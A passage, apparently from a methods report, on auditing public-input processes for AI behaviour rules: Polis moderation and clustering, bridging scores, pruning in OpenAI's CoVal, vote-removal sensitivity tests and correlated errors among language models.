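When the same people voted on both versions of a statement, the auditor must decide how to count someone who agreed with only one. Counting that person as a supporter raises the score, and requiring agreement with both lowers it. If the idea passes under only one of these rules, the auditor should report both results.

### Pruning criteria in CoVal

OpenAI's *CoVal* project (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combined merging with much heavier pruning. About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged chatbot responses to sensitive questions. For each question, participants rated six prepared criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. Language models removed unusable criteria, leaving an average of 15.4 per question. A language model and human reviewers then merged similar criteria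 and chose up to four that had high average ratings and didn't conflict.

To test the criteria, 982 people each ranked three responses to up to 20 of 140 questions. The three were the response that people had ranked highest in the first study and two rewrites of it. The full and pruned criteria put about 90% of the pairs of responses in the same order, and matched the participants' combined ranking on 75% and 76% of pairs, respectively.

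This is good evidence that most of the pruned criteria made little difference to these rankings. But with 90% agreement, about 42 of the 420 pairs (three for each of the 140 questions) would still change order. If each of these pairs belonged to a different question, pruning would change the ranking for 30% of the questions. Agreement might also be different for responses written independently, since the three responses to each question were so closely related.

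Pruning can also remove a viewpoint even when the rankings stay similar. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full list was that the model should give relevant Islamic context, and another was that it should not add religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The pruned list omits both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that pruning favours the dominant views among participants and call for sensitivity analyses of this step. They also suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether the ranking of models stays the same, which would be a leave-one-out test.

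In CoVal, unlike in Polis, participants never saw one another's criteria, so a new criterion could not influence other people's ratings, but only its author rated it. One author's rating of 9 is higher than an average of 7 from sixteen people, but it is much weaker evidence of public opinion. When scoring responses with the full list, OpenAI corrects for this by multiplying each average by the fourth root of the number of raters, which would give these two criteria weights of 9 and 14. An auditor of the pruned lists should check how many of the chosen criteria had only one rater, then ask other participants to rate those.

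### Restoring rejected statements

A rejected statement can be restored only if it has votes, and some already do. About half of the conversations in Gelauff's collection did not use strict moderation, so participants could vote on each new statement until a moderator rejected it. Polis then leaves those votes out when it forms groups, but keeps them in the exported file. Gelauff found 180,944 votes on statements that moderators later rejected. About 11% of them were agree votes that Polis automatically recorded for the people who submitted the statements. An auditor should remove these automatic votes before calculating a score.

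Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from other people with statements in the same conversation that had the same number of votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 14.1). Most of the difference came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher, which could be chance.

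This suggests that the moderators mostly removed statements that people found confusing or irrelevant. On average, restoring such statements would probably not change the list much, because a pass lowers a statement's GAC score as much as a disagreement does. For example, a drop from 85% to 76% agreement in both groups lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.58. But the 1,212 statements could still include a few popular ones, which an average wouldn't show. The comparison also leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone else could vote.

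Rejection rates vary widely between conversations. Conveners rejected 48.3% of all participants' statements in exhaustible conversations and 44.8% in open-ended ones, but only 14.0% and 30.1% in the median conversation of each type. The overall rates are higher because a few large conversations were heavily moderated, so an auditor should be careful about treating any one rate as normal. About one statement in six was neither accepted nor rejected. Under strict moderation participants never saw these either, so the auditor should include them among the statements to restore.

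Some rejected statements already appear among the accepted ones in a corrected form, because conveners can reword a statement only by replacing it. Of the seeds that conveners added during the voting, 9.8% nearly duplicated an earlier statement from a participant, while only 0.2% nearly duplicated a later one. Restoring a rejected original would add a clone of its corrected version, so the auditor should first check each rejected statement against the accepted ones.

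### Using a second moderator

A second moderator can review all the submissions using the same written criteria, without seeing the first moderator's decisions. The auditor can then delete the columns for statements that only the second moderator rejected, and restore those that only the first rejected. This rerun is more realistic than restoring everything, which would bring back a lot of spam.

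A language model could do this cheaply, but its disagreements with human moderators are informative only if it moderates well enough. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) tested the model Mixtral on five Polis datasets that people had already moderated. Its F1 score combines the share of human rejections that the model also made with the share of the model's rejections that people had also made. A perfect score is 1, and the best of eight prompting methods averaged 0.24. The model rejected only 6% of the statements that people had accepted.

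In the largest dataset, from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, human moderators had rejected 289 of 896 statements. Judging by the published scores, the model found only about one in six of these, partly because Polis moderators also remove duplicates, which the model couldn't recognise when it judged each statement separately. Newer models would probably do much better, especially if given the whole list. Even so, the auditor should record the reason for each rejection, so that a missed duplicate doesn't count as a disagreement about values.

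Bhatia and Sukthankar argue that wrongly rejecting a statement does more harm than wrongly accepting one. Participants can vote down a bad statement that a moderator accepts, but a statement that a moderator rejects is unlikely to be reconsidered. This is a reason to spend most of the audit's money on statements that the first moderator rejected and the second would keep.

### What a restored statement would need

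Before collecting new votes, the auditor can calculate how much support a restored statement would need. To displace S4 in the invented consultation, it must score more than 0.748. If both groups agree with it at the same rate, that rate must be above the square root of 0.748, about 0.865. If 95% of one group agree, 79% of the other is enough. If fewer than 74.8% of either group agree, the statement can't displace S4 even if everyone in the other group supports it.

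The next question is how many people to ask. For a group with true agreement $P$, the sample size needed for a 95% margin of error $m$ is about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,P(1-P)}{m^2}$$

With $P$ at 0.85 and a margin of 5 points, the auditor needs 196 people per group. Group B has only 80 members, so the auditor would have to recruit more. If 40% of recruits belong to group B, finding 196 of them takes about 490 recruits.

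Even this many votes would settle only the clearer cases. The score multiplies two uncertain shares, so its margin of error near 0.748 is about 0.06. A restored statement with 92% agreement in each group would score 0.85 and almost certainly deserve a place, while one with 80% would score 0.64 and almost certainly not deserve one. For scores between these, the auditor should report that the result is uncertain.

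Testing every rejected statement this precisely would take many participants. In 2023, CIP left out 852 submissions, and about 35% of participants were in the smaller opinion group. Getting 196 votes from that group would take about 555 votes per statement. At 38 votes per person, testing all 852 would take more than 12,000 people. If a second moderator wanted to keep 43 of them (about 5%) and the auditor tested only those, the auditor would need about 630 people.

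The auditor can save more votes by stopping early. If only 15 of the first 30 people from one group agree with a statement, the true share of that group who agree is very unlikely to reach 74.8%, so the auditor can use the remaining votes for other statements.

### The smallest removal that changes the result

An auditor can remove votes instead of statements, looking for the smallest set whose removal changes the list. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for Chatbot Arena in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare responses from two AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method then turns the wins and losses into a score for each model.

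Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the team estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated the scores exactly. Because the recalculation is exact, any change they report is real, but the search can miss a small set of votes that would also produce one.

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. A language model given the responses classified both votes as unusual. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

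Other rankings were harder to change. In MT-bench, experts judged responses to 80 carefully designed questions, and changing the ranking took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the better questions and expert judges explain the difference. The gap between the top models also matters, since closely ranked models are easier to swap.

The result of the invented consultation is easy to change too. Removing one of the 1,200 votes, cast by a member of group B who didn't agree with S5, raises S5's score to 0.749, just above S4's 0.748. For a statement in the 2023 process with the median score of 0.70 and about 49 votes from the smaller group, removing two votes by people in that group who didn't agree would raise the score to about 0.73, above the cut-off of 0.723, if the groups stayed the same.

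This is a worst-case test, because the auditor picks the votes that matter most. Losing two votes at random would rarely have the same effect, and the noise floor is a better guide to ordinary chance. The test is most useful for finding which votes to inspect. If they come from someone who agreed with everything or voted faster than anyone can read, the auditor has found a flaw in the data. Votes that are ordinary disagreements should stay in, and the convener should tell readers that the statements on either side of the cut-off were nearly tied.

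## Changing how participants are sorted into opinion groups

An auditor can keep every statement and vote and change only how participants are grouped. GAC multiplies the groups' levels of support, so a statement's score depends on how many groups there are and who is in them. Polis works out the groups from the votes in several steps, each of which a reasonable analyst could have done differently.

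### How Polis forms the groups

Polis first leaves out participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, unless they voted on every available statement. Small and colleagues call the number somewhat arbitrary, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" and says the threshold is sometimes stricter. Polis also sets every vote on a rejected statement to zero.

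Polis then fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. In the 2023 process, about 86% of the cells in the vote matrix were empty, so most of the numbers used to form the two opinion groups were these averages.

Polis then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each participant as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. PCA finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis uses these two directions as the axes of a flat map. People who cast few votes land near the centre because most of the entries in their row are averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. For someone with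 38 votes on 275 statements, the factor is 2.7.

Polis then groups the points by k-means. This algorithm places $k$ centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. To save computing, Polis first forms 100 small clusters, then sorts those into two, three, four and five groups. It chooses among these by the silhouette coefficient, which compares a participant's average distance $a$ from the other members of their own group with their average distance $b$ from the members of the nearest other group:

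$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average close to 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and an average close to 0 means they overlap. The best number of groups can switch back and forth as votes come in, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

Polis repeats these steps throughout the conversation. To save time, it starts each update from the axes, centres and number of groups that the previous update produced, so the final groups depend partly on the conversation's history.

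### Missing votes and the map

Grossi objects that filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. He mentions that Remesh predicts these votes with more sophisticated algorithms, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes methods that infer them from patterns in the votes people did cast. Better predictions should give a better map, but his objection would still apply because people would still be assigned votes they never cast. An auditor can compare the methods' accuracy by hiding a tenth of the real votes and checking how well each method predicts them.

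If nearly everyone who votes on a statement agrees with it, filling in zeros for the people who never saw it makes them look like people who passed on it. The software may then sort participants partly by how many votes they cast, so the auditor should check whether the groups differ in the number of votes per person.

A third option is to compare two people only on statements they both judged. This avoids filling in missing votes, but if Polis had chosen statements at random in 2023, two participants with 38 votes each would have had only about five statements in common.

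The correction for people with few votes assumes that the statements a person saw were typical, but Polis tends to show divisive ones first. Small and colleagues call their approach to missing data "somewhat ad hoc" for this reason. They had also found a bug that counted rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on. If the bug was still there in 2023, when CIP rejected 852 submissions, the correction factor for a typical participant would have been about 1.1 instead of 2.7, and people with few votes would have stayed bunched in the middle.

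The map also leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber that Small and colleagues describe, the first axis captured 22% of the variation and the second 6.2%, leaving out nearly 72%. Two people could therefore be close together on the map and still disagree about many statements. The auditor can keep more dimensions and cluster the participants in those.

Grossi adds that PCA isn't designed for yes-or-no data. Logistic PCA suits such data because it models each person's probability of agreeing instead of treating votes as measurements on a continuous scale. An analyst who uses it has to decide whether a pass counts as a "no" or as a missing vote. Red Dwarf, an open-source version of the Polis calculations, makes some of these changes easy to try. Polis Community's *API Reference* lists two other mapping methods, PaCMAP and LocalMAP, which aim to keep similar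 voters close together. Neither was made for yes-or-no votes, and maps of this type can make groups look more separate than they are.

### Other ways to draw the groups

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* states that there is no one right way to find groups and that k-means is "very limited" in the patterns it can detect. The method is, however, predictable and easy to interpret. Grossi questions its fairness, because minimising the total squared distance between people and their groups' centres may leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

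Fair clustering replaces this objective. In one version, if 1,000 participants are sorted into four groups, the goal is that no 250 of them would all be closer to some new centre than to their nearest existing one. Such groups don't always exist, so algorithms can guarantee this only approximately. The Leiden algorithm is another alternative, which links each person to similar voters and looks for densely connected communities. The analyst chooses how fine-grained the groups should be but doesn't set their number directly.

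Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, wanted groups of equal size, which k-means often fails to produce. They cut the map into slices like a pizza, each with the planned number of people. They used this method to divide a residents' committee that awarded arts funding in Winterthur, Switzerland, into six discussion groups. Using equal slices to score statements would stop a tiny group from having as much influence as a large one, but it might split up people who agree.

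The groups need not come from an algorithm. *Technical Onboarding*, a guide for people who work on tools like Polis, points out that a person can mark groups on the map by eye. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* suggests defining groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. A convener could also group people by age or region, which helps in an audit because deleting a statement can't change those groups. But whoever defines the groups also decides which minorities can keep a statement's score low.

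Polis doesn't let conveners set the number of groups. *Confused user experience with Polis*, a discussion on the project's GitHub site, explains that a convener might choose the number that best fits a "desired" narrative. This restriction prevents one kind of manipulation, but it also keeps conveners from seeing how much the result depends on the number of groups.

### Why the number of groups matters

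A statement with 85% agreement in every group has a GAC of 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three. Splitting a group never raises a score, because the product of the two parts' agreement shares can't exceed the lower share, which can't exceed the share in the original group.

Suppose the software splits group A in the invented consultation into two halves of 60 people, A1 and A2. The halves differ on S3, "Stay neutral on politics", and S4, "Refuse illegal requests", but agree equally with all the other statements.

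| Statement | A1 | A2 | B | GAC, two groups | GAC, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Tell the truth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.857 |
| S2 Explain simply | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.828 | 0.745 |
| S3 Stay neutral on politics | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.782 | 0.716 |
| S4 Refuse illegal requests | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.748 | 0.627 |
| S5 Protect privacy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.739 | 0.710 |
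| S6 Respect free speech | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.486 |

S5 replaces S4 on the list of four, although nobody has changed a vote. The main reason is that group A now supplies two of the three numbers in the product, and group A likes privacy more than it likes refusing illegal requests. Splitting a group increases its influence, much as adding a clone gives an idea extra places on the list. The disagreement between the two halves explains very little. If 85% of each half had agreed with S4, it would have scored 0.636 and still lost to S5.

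A fixed cut-off makes the effect larger. At a cut-off of 0.723, five statements pass with two groups, but only S1 and S2 pass with three. The 2023 process was less vulnerable to this because the team adopted a fixed number of ideas. More groups would have lowered both the scores and the cut-off, so the list could have changed only if the statements' ranking had changed.

With more groups, each group also has fewer votes, so the 1 and 2 that Polis adds to the counts have more effect. If a statement has 139 votes, the average in 2023, and 85% agreement in every group, its score is about 2% lower than the plain product of the shares when the votes are divided evenly between two groups, and 13% lower when they are divided among five. A statement that arrived late and collected few votes therefore has its score lowered more when there are many groups.

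### Scores that depend less on the number

One remedy is to take the geometric mean, which is the $k$th root of the product for $k$ groups:

$$\mathrm{GM}(s)=\Big(\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)\Big)^{1/k}$$

A statement with 85% agreement in every group now scores 0.85 however many groups there are. In the example, S1 to S5 all pass a cut-off of 0.85 under both groupings. But taking a root doesn't change the order of the statements, so S5 still takes fourth place from S4 when group A splits. S6 also rises from 0.73 to 0.79, only because group A counts twice.

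Weighting the groups by size fixes the double counting. Each group's share is raised to the power of the group's fraction of all participants, so splitting a group into two identical halves doesn't change the score. S5 then beats S4 under both groupings, by 0.879 to 0.862 with two groups and by 0.879 to 0.858 with three. But small groups lose most of their protection, which defeats the purpose of a score designed to let even a small group block a statement. If 30% of a group containing a tenth of the participants agree with a statement, along with 95% of everyone else, the ordinary geometric mean is 0.53, while the weighted one is 0.85.

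A third possibility is to score each statement by its agreement in the least favourable group, as Remesh does. Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change this score either, but S4 still falls behind S5 when group A splits, with 0.75 against 0.77. Chance also pulls the lowest figure down further as groups are added. If 139 votes are divided evenly among groups whose true agreement is 85%, the lowest observed share will average about 0.83 with two groups and 0.77 with five.

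All three remedies leave some dependence on the grouping, so the auditor can't remove it by choosing a better formula. Calculating the geometric mean in every rerun is still worthwhile, because it separates the automatic fall in scores from real changes in the order.

### Recomputing the groups in real conversations

Gelauff tested how much the reported number of groups depends on the history of a conversation. For 112 of the conversations in his collection, he recomputed the groups from the final votes, using Polis's own range of two to five groups but not starting from earlier updates. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9.

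| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The fresh calculation produced four or five groups in 24% of conversations, compared with 8% in the original. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. But a convener who used a fixed GAC cut-off could easily have adopted a shorter list in many of those 33 conversations, purely because of how the software started its last calculation.

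The membership of the reported groups is harder to check, because nobody can reproduce it from an exported file. The export leaves out the earlier states and the times at which Polis calculated them, and Gelauff also found several bugs in the code. So an auditor who gets different groups from the exported votes has not necessarily made a mistake.

Polis begins its first PCA from a random starting point. In another test, Gelauff repeated the calculation from six different starting points for each of 180 conversations. The results were identical in 97.8% of cases, as one would expect, because the calculation pulls almost any starting direction towards the direction of greatest spread. The random starting point therefore rarely matters, but this result could give a false sense of security about the groups. All six runs used the same order of votes, the same way to fill in missing votes and the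 same number of groups, so the test doesn't show whether the groups would survive a change in any of these.

It also doesn't cover the starting centres for k-means, which can change the groups. Red Dwarf has a setting modelled on Polis that picks the centres from the data by a fixed rule. Changing the random seed doesn't change these centres, so the auditor has to supply different ones to test their effect, which Red Dwarf allows.

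Polis's range of group counts starts at two, so it will normally split even a public with no real camps into two groups. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, which keeps each statement's totals but destroys any pattern across statements. If the real votes give a silhouette no higher than the shuffled votes do, the auditor has little reason to treat the groups as camps.

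### Lists made without groups

Some methods choose a representative list straight from the votes. Grossi describes two ways to score a whole list $X$, where $A_i$ is the set of ideas that participant $i$ approves of and $N$ is the set of participants:

$$\text{proportional: }\sum_{i\in N}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{|A_i\cap X|}\frac1\ell\qquad\qquad \text{coverage: }\big|\{i\in N: A_i\cap X\neq\emptyset\}\big|$$

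Under the proportional score, each person adds 1 to the total for the first idea on the list that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Coverage is the number of people who approve of at least one idea on the list.

Suppose four places are to be filled from five rules. Of 200 people, 150 agree with the first four rules and reject the fifth, while the other 50 agree only with the fifth. Replacing one of the four majority rules with the minority's rule raises the proportional score from 312.5 to 325, so the minority gets one place in four, matching its share of the participants. Coverage also rises, from 150 to 200 people. If the software had found these two groups, each of the five rules would have a plain GAC of zero.

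*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) keeps an ordinary score for comments but adds a condition called justified representation. For a list of $k$ comments, if at least $1/k$ of participants approve of the same comment, the list must include a comment that at least one of those participants approves of. This method also doesn't require clusters.

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) reports a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. The trial compared Polis's cluster-based summary of a discussion with two others. One used an algorithm from social choice theory that aims to include every perspective, and the other used one from argumentation theory that aims to keep comments within a perspective from contradicting each other. Participants judged how well the summaries represented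 their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis's.

This is evidence that people can feel better represented without clusters, but it doesn't establish which rules an AI system should follow, because a good summary can include opposing views while a constitution has to guide a single response. The trial also compared whole methods of summarising, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the clustering. Venkat concludes that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real use.

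An audit that uses a proportional list tests something different from one that uses GAC, because the list can include a rule that most people reject. The list belongs in a separate grid, along with the ranking by overall support.

### Running and reporting the comparison

Gelauff advises conveners to reanalyse the complete data after a conversation closes, and to be explicit about what they want from the analysis. The auditor should do the same with several ways of grouping participants, fixed in advance so that nobody can pick a favourite afterwards.

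| Grouping to run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The groups Polis reported | The convener's result |
| Polis's method with a fresh start | The history of the conversation |
| Two, three, four and five groups | The number of groups |
| Another way to fill in missing votes | Invented votes |
| More dimensions, or a method for yes-or-no data | The map |
| Fair clustering, Leiden or equal slices | k-means |
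| Groups by age, region or chosen answers | Groups based on votes |
| Random groups of the original sizes | Whether the groups matter at all |

When participants are sorted into groups at random, each group supports a statement about as much as participants do overall. In the invented consultation, S5 would therefore usually replace S4, which has less overall support.

A few details of the Polis files can make these reruns inaccurate. The auditor has to exclude rejected statements and those that only ask about participants' backgrounds, as well as unmoderated statements if strict moderation was on. Gelauff also found that the database stores "agree" as −1 while the exported file stores it as +1. Reversing the sign would mirror the map without changing the groups, so the error would be hard to notice there, but every GAC score would measure disagreement instead of agreement.

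To compare two groupings, the auditor can use the adjusted Rand index, which asks of each pair of participants whether both groupings put them together. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of people who are in group $i$ of the first grouping and group $j$ of the second, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and let $n$ be the number of participants:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\Big[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\Big]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom n2}$$

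$E$ is the number of pairs expected to be together in both groupings by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The index doesn't depend on what the groups are called, and it works when the two groupings have different numbers of groups. Both groupings must cover the same people, so if a rerun lowers the seven-vote minimum, the auditor should compare only the participants who appear in both.

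The second clustering method in the earlier grid, which moved ten people from group A to group B, has an index of 0.81 against the original. Splitting group A in half gives 0.64. Both changes replace S4 with S5, so the list can change even when the index is fairly high. The list can also stay the same when the index is low, because a statement that nearly everyone supports will stay on it under almost any grouping.

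For every grouping, the auditor should therefore print the adopted list beside the index, along with the number and size of the groups and the fewest votes that any group cast on an adopted statement. For the invented consultation, this would show that S1, S2 and S3 stay on the list when ten people change groups and when group A splits, while S4 is adopted only under the convener's original grouping.

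## Having other people or other models write the options

If the convener's seed statements left out an idea and no participant thought of it, the stored votes contain no data on it, so the auditor needs new statements and new people to judge them. Huang and colleagues thought their 21 seed statements were unlikely to have affected the 2023 result, but didn't test this. Several designs could test it, at very different costs.

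### Comparing two sets of drafts

The cheapest design needs no participants: a second team writes its own seed statements without seeing the first team's, and coders match the two sets by meaning. Both teams should work from the same brief, with the same number of statements and length limit. The second team shouldn't see the developer's existing rules. Seven of the 2023 seeds drew on Anthropic's constitution, and another team consulting that document would probably have borrowed many of the same ideas. Someone other than the convener should pick the team.

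Suppose a second team writes six statements for the invented consultation: "Be honest", "Use plain language", "Take no side in politics", "Keep personal data private", "Admit uncertainty" and "Treat everyone fairly". Four of these match ideas on the original menu and two are new. The second team missed two ideas on the original menu, refusing illegal requests and respecting free speech. Together the teams have found eight ideas.

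Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If two teams write $n_1$ and $n_2$ ideas and have $m$ in common, the estimated number of ideas is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here the estimate is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, so there is probably about one idea that neither team wrote down. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every idea is equally likely to occur to them. In practice, nearly everyone thinks of honesty, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, so the auditor should treat nine as a minimum.

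The estimate gets worse when the teams think alike. If they had shared five ideas out of six, the estimate would have been 7.2, and they would already have found seven. The menu would look almost complete, but the teams might have overlapped because they had the same blind spots.

### Why two language models may count as less than two sources

If an auditor uses language models from two companies as the two teams, the second menu takes seconds to write but may closely resemble the first. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), models from different families often gave strikingly similar answers to 100 open-ended prompts, some with long passages in the same words. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creativity tasks were much more alike than people's.

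Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

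*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If $k$ equally good sources have errors with correlation $r$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent sources:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

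If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, two models are equivalent to 1.13 independent sources, three are equivalent to 1.18, and adding more can never bring the total above 1.3. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1.67. These numbers are only a rough guide, because forecasting differs from writing rules and nobody appears to have measured the correlation for rules.

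A model and a human team from outside the AI industry would make a better pair. Two human teams can also be too similar, for example if both consist of AI researchers who have read the same papers. With three or more generators, the auditor can check for similarity by calculating how much each pair's ideas overlap. If two models share nine ideas in ten but each shares only half with the human team, the auditor should count the models as roughly one source. Two runs of the same model are even less independent than two different models.

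### Splitting participants between menus

Comparing drafts shows whether two menus differ, but not whether the difference changes how people vote. To test that, the auditor recruits one pool of people and randomly assigns each person to one menu. Both arms of the experiment should run at the same time, and the moderators shouldn't know which team wrote which seeds.

The simplest comparison uses a statement that appears on both menus. If about a fraction $p$ of people agree with it and each arm casts $n$ votes on it, the smallest difference that the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

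$$\Delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 people per arm who all judge a statement with 80% support, the smallest detectable difference is about 7 percentage points. But in an open-ended Polis consultation, most people never see a given statement. If each person votes on 34 of 275 statements, the average that Huang and colleagues report, a statement gets about 62 votes per arm, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 20 points. If a new set of options lowered support from 80% to 65%, the auditor would miss the change about half the time.

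| Votes per arm | Where the number comes from | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | All 500 people in each arm judge the statement | 7 points |
| 175 | The same, but counting only an opinion group with 35% of the people | 12 points |
| 100 | The invented consultation, split in two | 16 points |
| 62 | 500 people per arm, each judging 34 of 275 statements | 20 points |
| 40 | A typical Polis conversation, split in two | 25 points |

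The last row uses Gelauff's median of 79 votes per statement. The second row matters for GAC because a change confined to the smaller group is harder to detect.

### Anchor statements

The auditor can get around this by choosing a few anchor statements that everyone in both arms judges. Ten anchors would use 10 of each person's 34 votes, leaving the other 265 statements with about 45 votes each per arm instead of 62. The loss is modest because 62 votes were already too few to detect much.

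Testing ten anchors separately gives about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference, even if the menu has no effect. Using a stricter significance level of 0.5% for each anchor corrects for this, but raises the smallest detectable difference from 7 points to 9.

The timing of the anchors also matters. Polis lets conveners show participants the seed statements first, which is an easy way to make sure everyone judges the anchors. But someone who judges an anchor before reading the rest of the menu can't have been influenced by the rest of the menu. Early anchors are still useful for checking that the two arms are alike and for sorting people from both arms into the same opinion groups. To measure the menu's influence, the auditor should place other anchors after perhaps 20 votes, or in a short survey at the end.

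The menu may have had an effect even if the auditor finds no significant difference. With 500 people per arm, the difference in support has a margin of error of about 5 points, so an observed difference of 1 point in favour of the new menu is compatible with anything from 4 points against it to 6 points in favour. An auditor who wants to report that the menu made no difference should say beforehand how small an effect has to be to count as none. Ruling out an effect of more than 2 points takes over 3,000 people per arm, even if the observed difference is zero.

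### Repeating the whole process

Anchors can't show what participants would have written after reading different seeds. Finding that out requires repeating the whole process, including submissions, moderation and merging, with new participants.

People in the same conversation read one another's statements, so one early submission can affect everybody who arrives later. In a comparison of final lists, each conversation therefore counts as a single observation, however many people take part. Two runs with 500 people each provide only two observations, which is not enough.

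Suppose the auditor runs each of two seed sets twice and finds that lists from the same seeds are more alike than lists from different seeds. There are only three ways to divide four runs into two pairs, so chance alone would produce this result one time in three. With four runs per seed set, there are 35 ways to divide the eight runs into two groups of four, and the chance falls to about 3%. Eight conversations with 125 people each would use 1,000 people, about as many as the 2023 process. Each would be small compared with the median conversation in Gelauff's collection, which had 332 participants. Small conversations collect fewer submissions than large ones, but eight small ones are still better for this comparison than two large ones.

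The convener's original run shouldn't be one of the eight. Public opinion about AI may have changed since then, and the auditor would mistake that for an effect of the seeds.

### A menu written by critics

Another independent team may miss the same things as the convener, especially if its members have a similar background. An auditor can ask critics of the process to write a counterfactual menu of options that the convener could reasonably have offered but didn't. Writing this menu is cheap, but testing it requires people to vote on it, so the total cost depends on which of the other designs the auditor uses with it.

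Critics have an incentive to write statements that will win. For example, "Never help anyone hurt a child" would get nearly unanimous support and push another rule off a list of fixed length, although it would probably change little about how the chatbot behaves. To prevent this, the auditor can ask critics before the vote to name a request the chatbot would handle differently under their rule. Someone independent should also check that each statement meets the convener's published moderation criteria. Critics with different politics should take part, since each camp will notice different omissions.

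Suppose critics of the invented consultation propose "Admit uncertainty", and 91% of group A and 84% of group B agree with it. It scores 0.764 and takes fourth place from S4, but its lead of 0.016 is smaller than the standard error of either score. The auditor can report that the original menu left out an idea about as popular as one the convener adopted, but not that the public prefers the new idea to the adopted one.

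If people reject all the critics' statements, that is some evidence that the menu was complete, and the auditor should say how strong that evidence is. For example, if none of 20 statements reaches the list, up to 14% of similar statements might still reach it (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

Polis automatically records an agree vote for each statement's author, who may not actually agree with it. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, and predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5% of the 6,980 statements he could score. Removing the automatic votes matters most when critics write statements on behalf of people whose views they don't share.

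### OpenAI's collective alignment study

A menu can also consist of chatbot responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The participants were the roughly 1,000 people who supplied the criteria for CoVal. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking.

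OpenAI chose the prompts, and language models wrote the responses. According to Hitzig and colleagues, the prompts covered 12 principles of the February 2025 Model Spec that people might reasonably disagree about. Choosing prompts this way is sensible for testing those principles, but it can't show what the Spec leaves out. Participants could write a criterion nobody had thought of, but they could not add a response that followed it.

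The two published accounts of the responses differ slightly. The August account describes three responses meant to cover different realistic opinions, plus one from GPT-4o. Hitzig and colleagues describe generating responses for a range of viewpoints and then picking four at random. An auditor should find out which is right, because including the company's own default answer in every set is a different choice from sampling all four at random.

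OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

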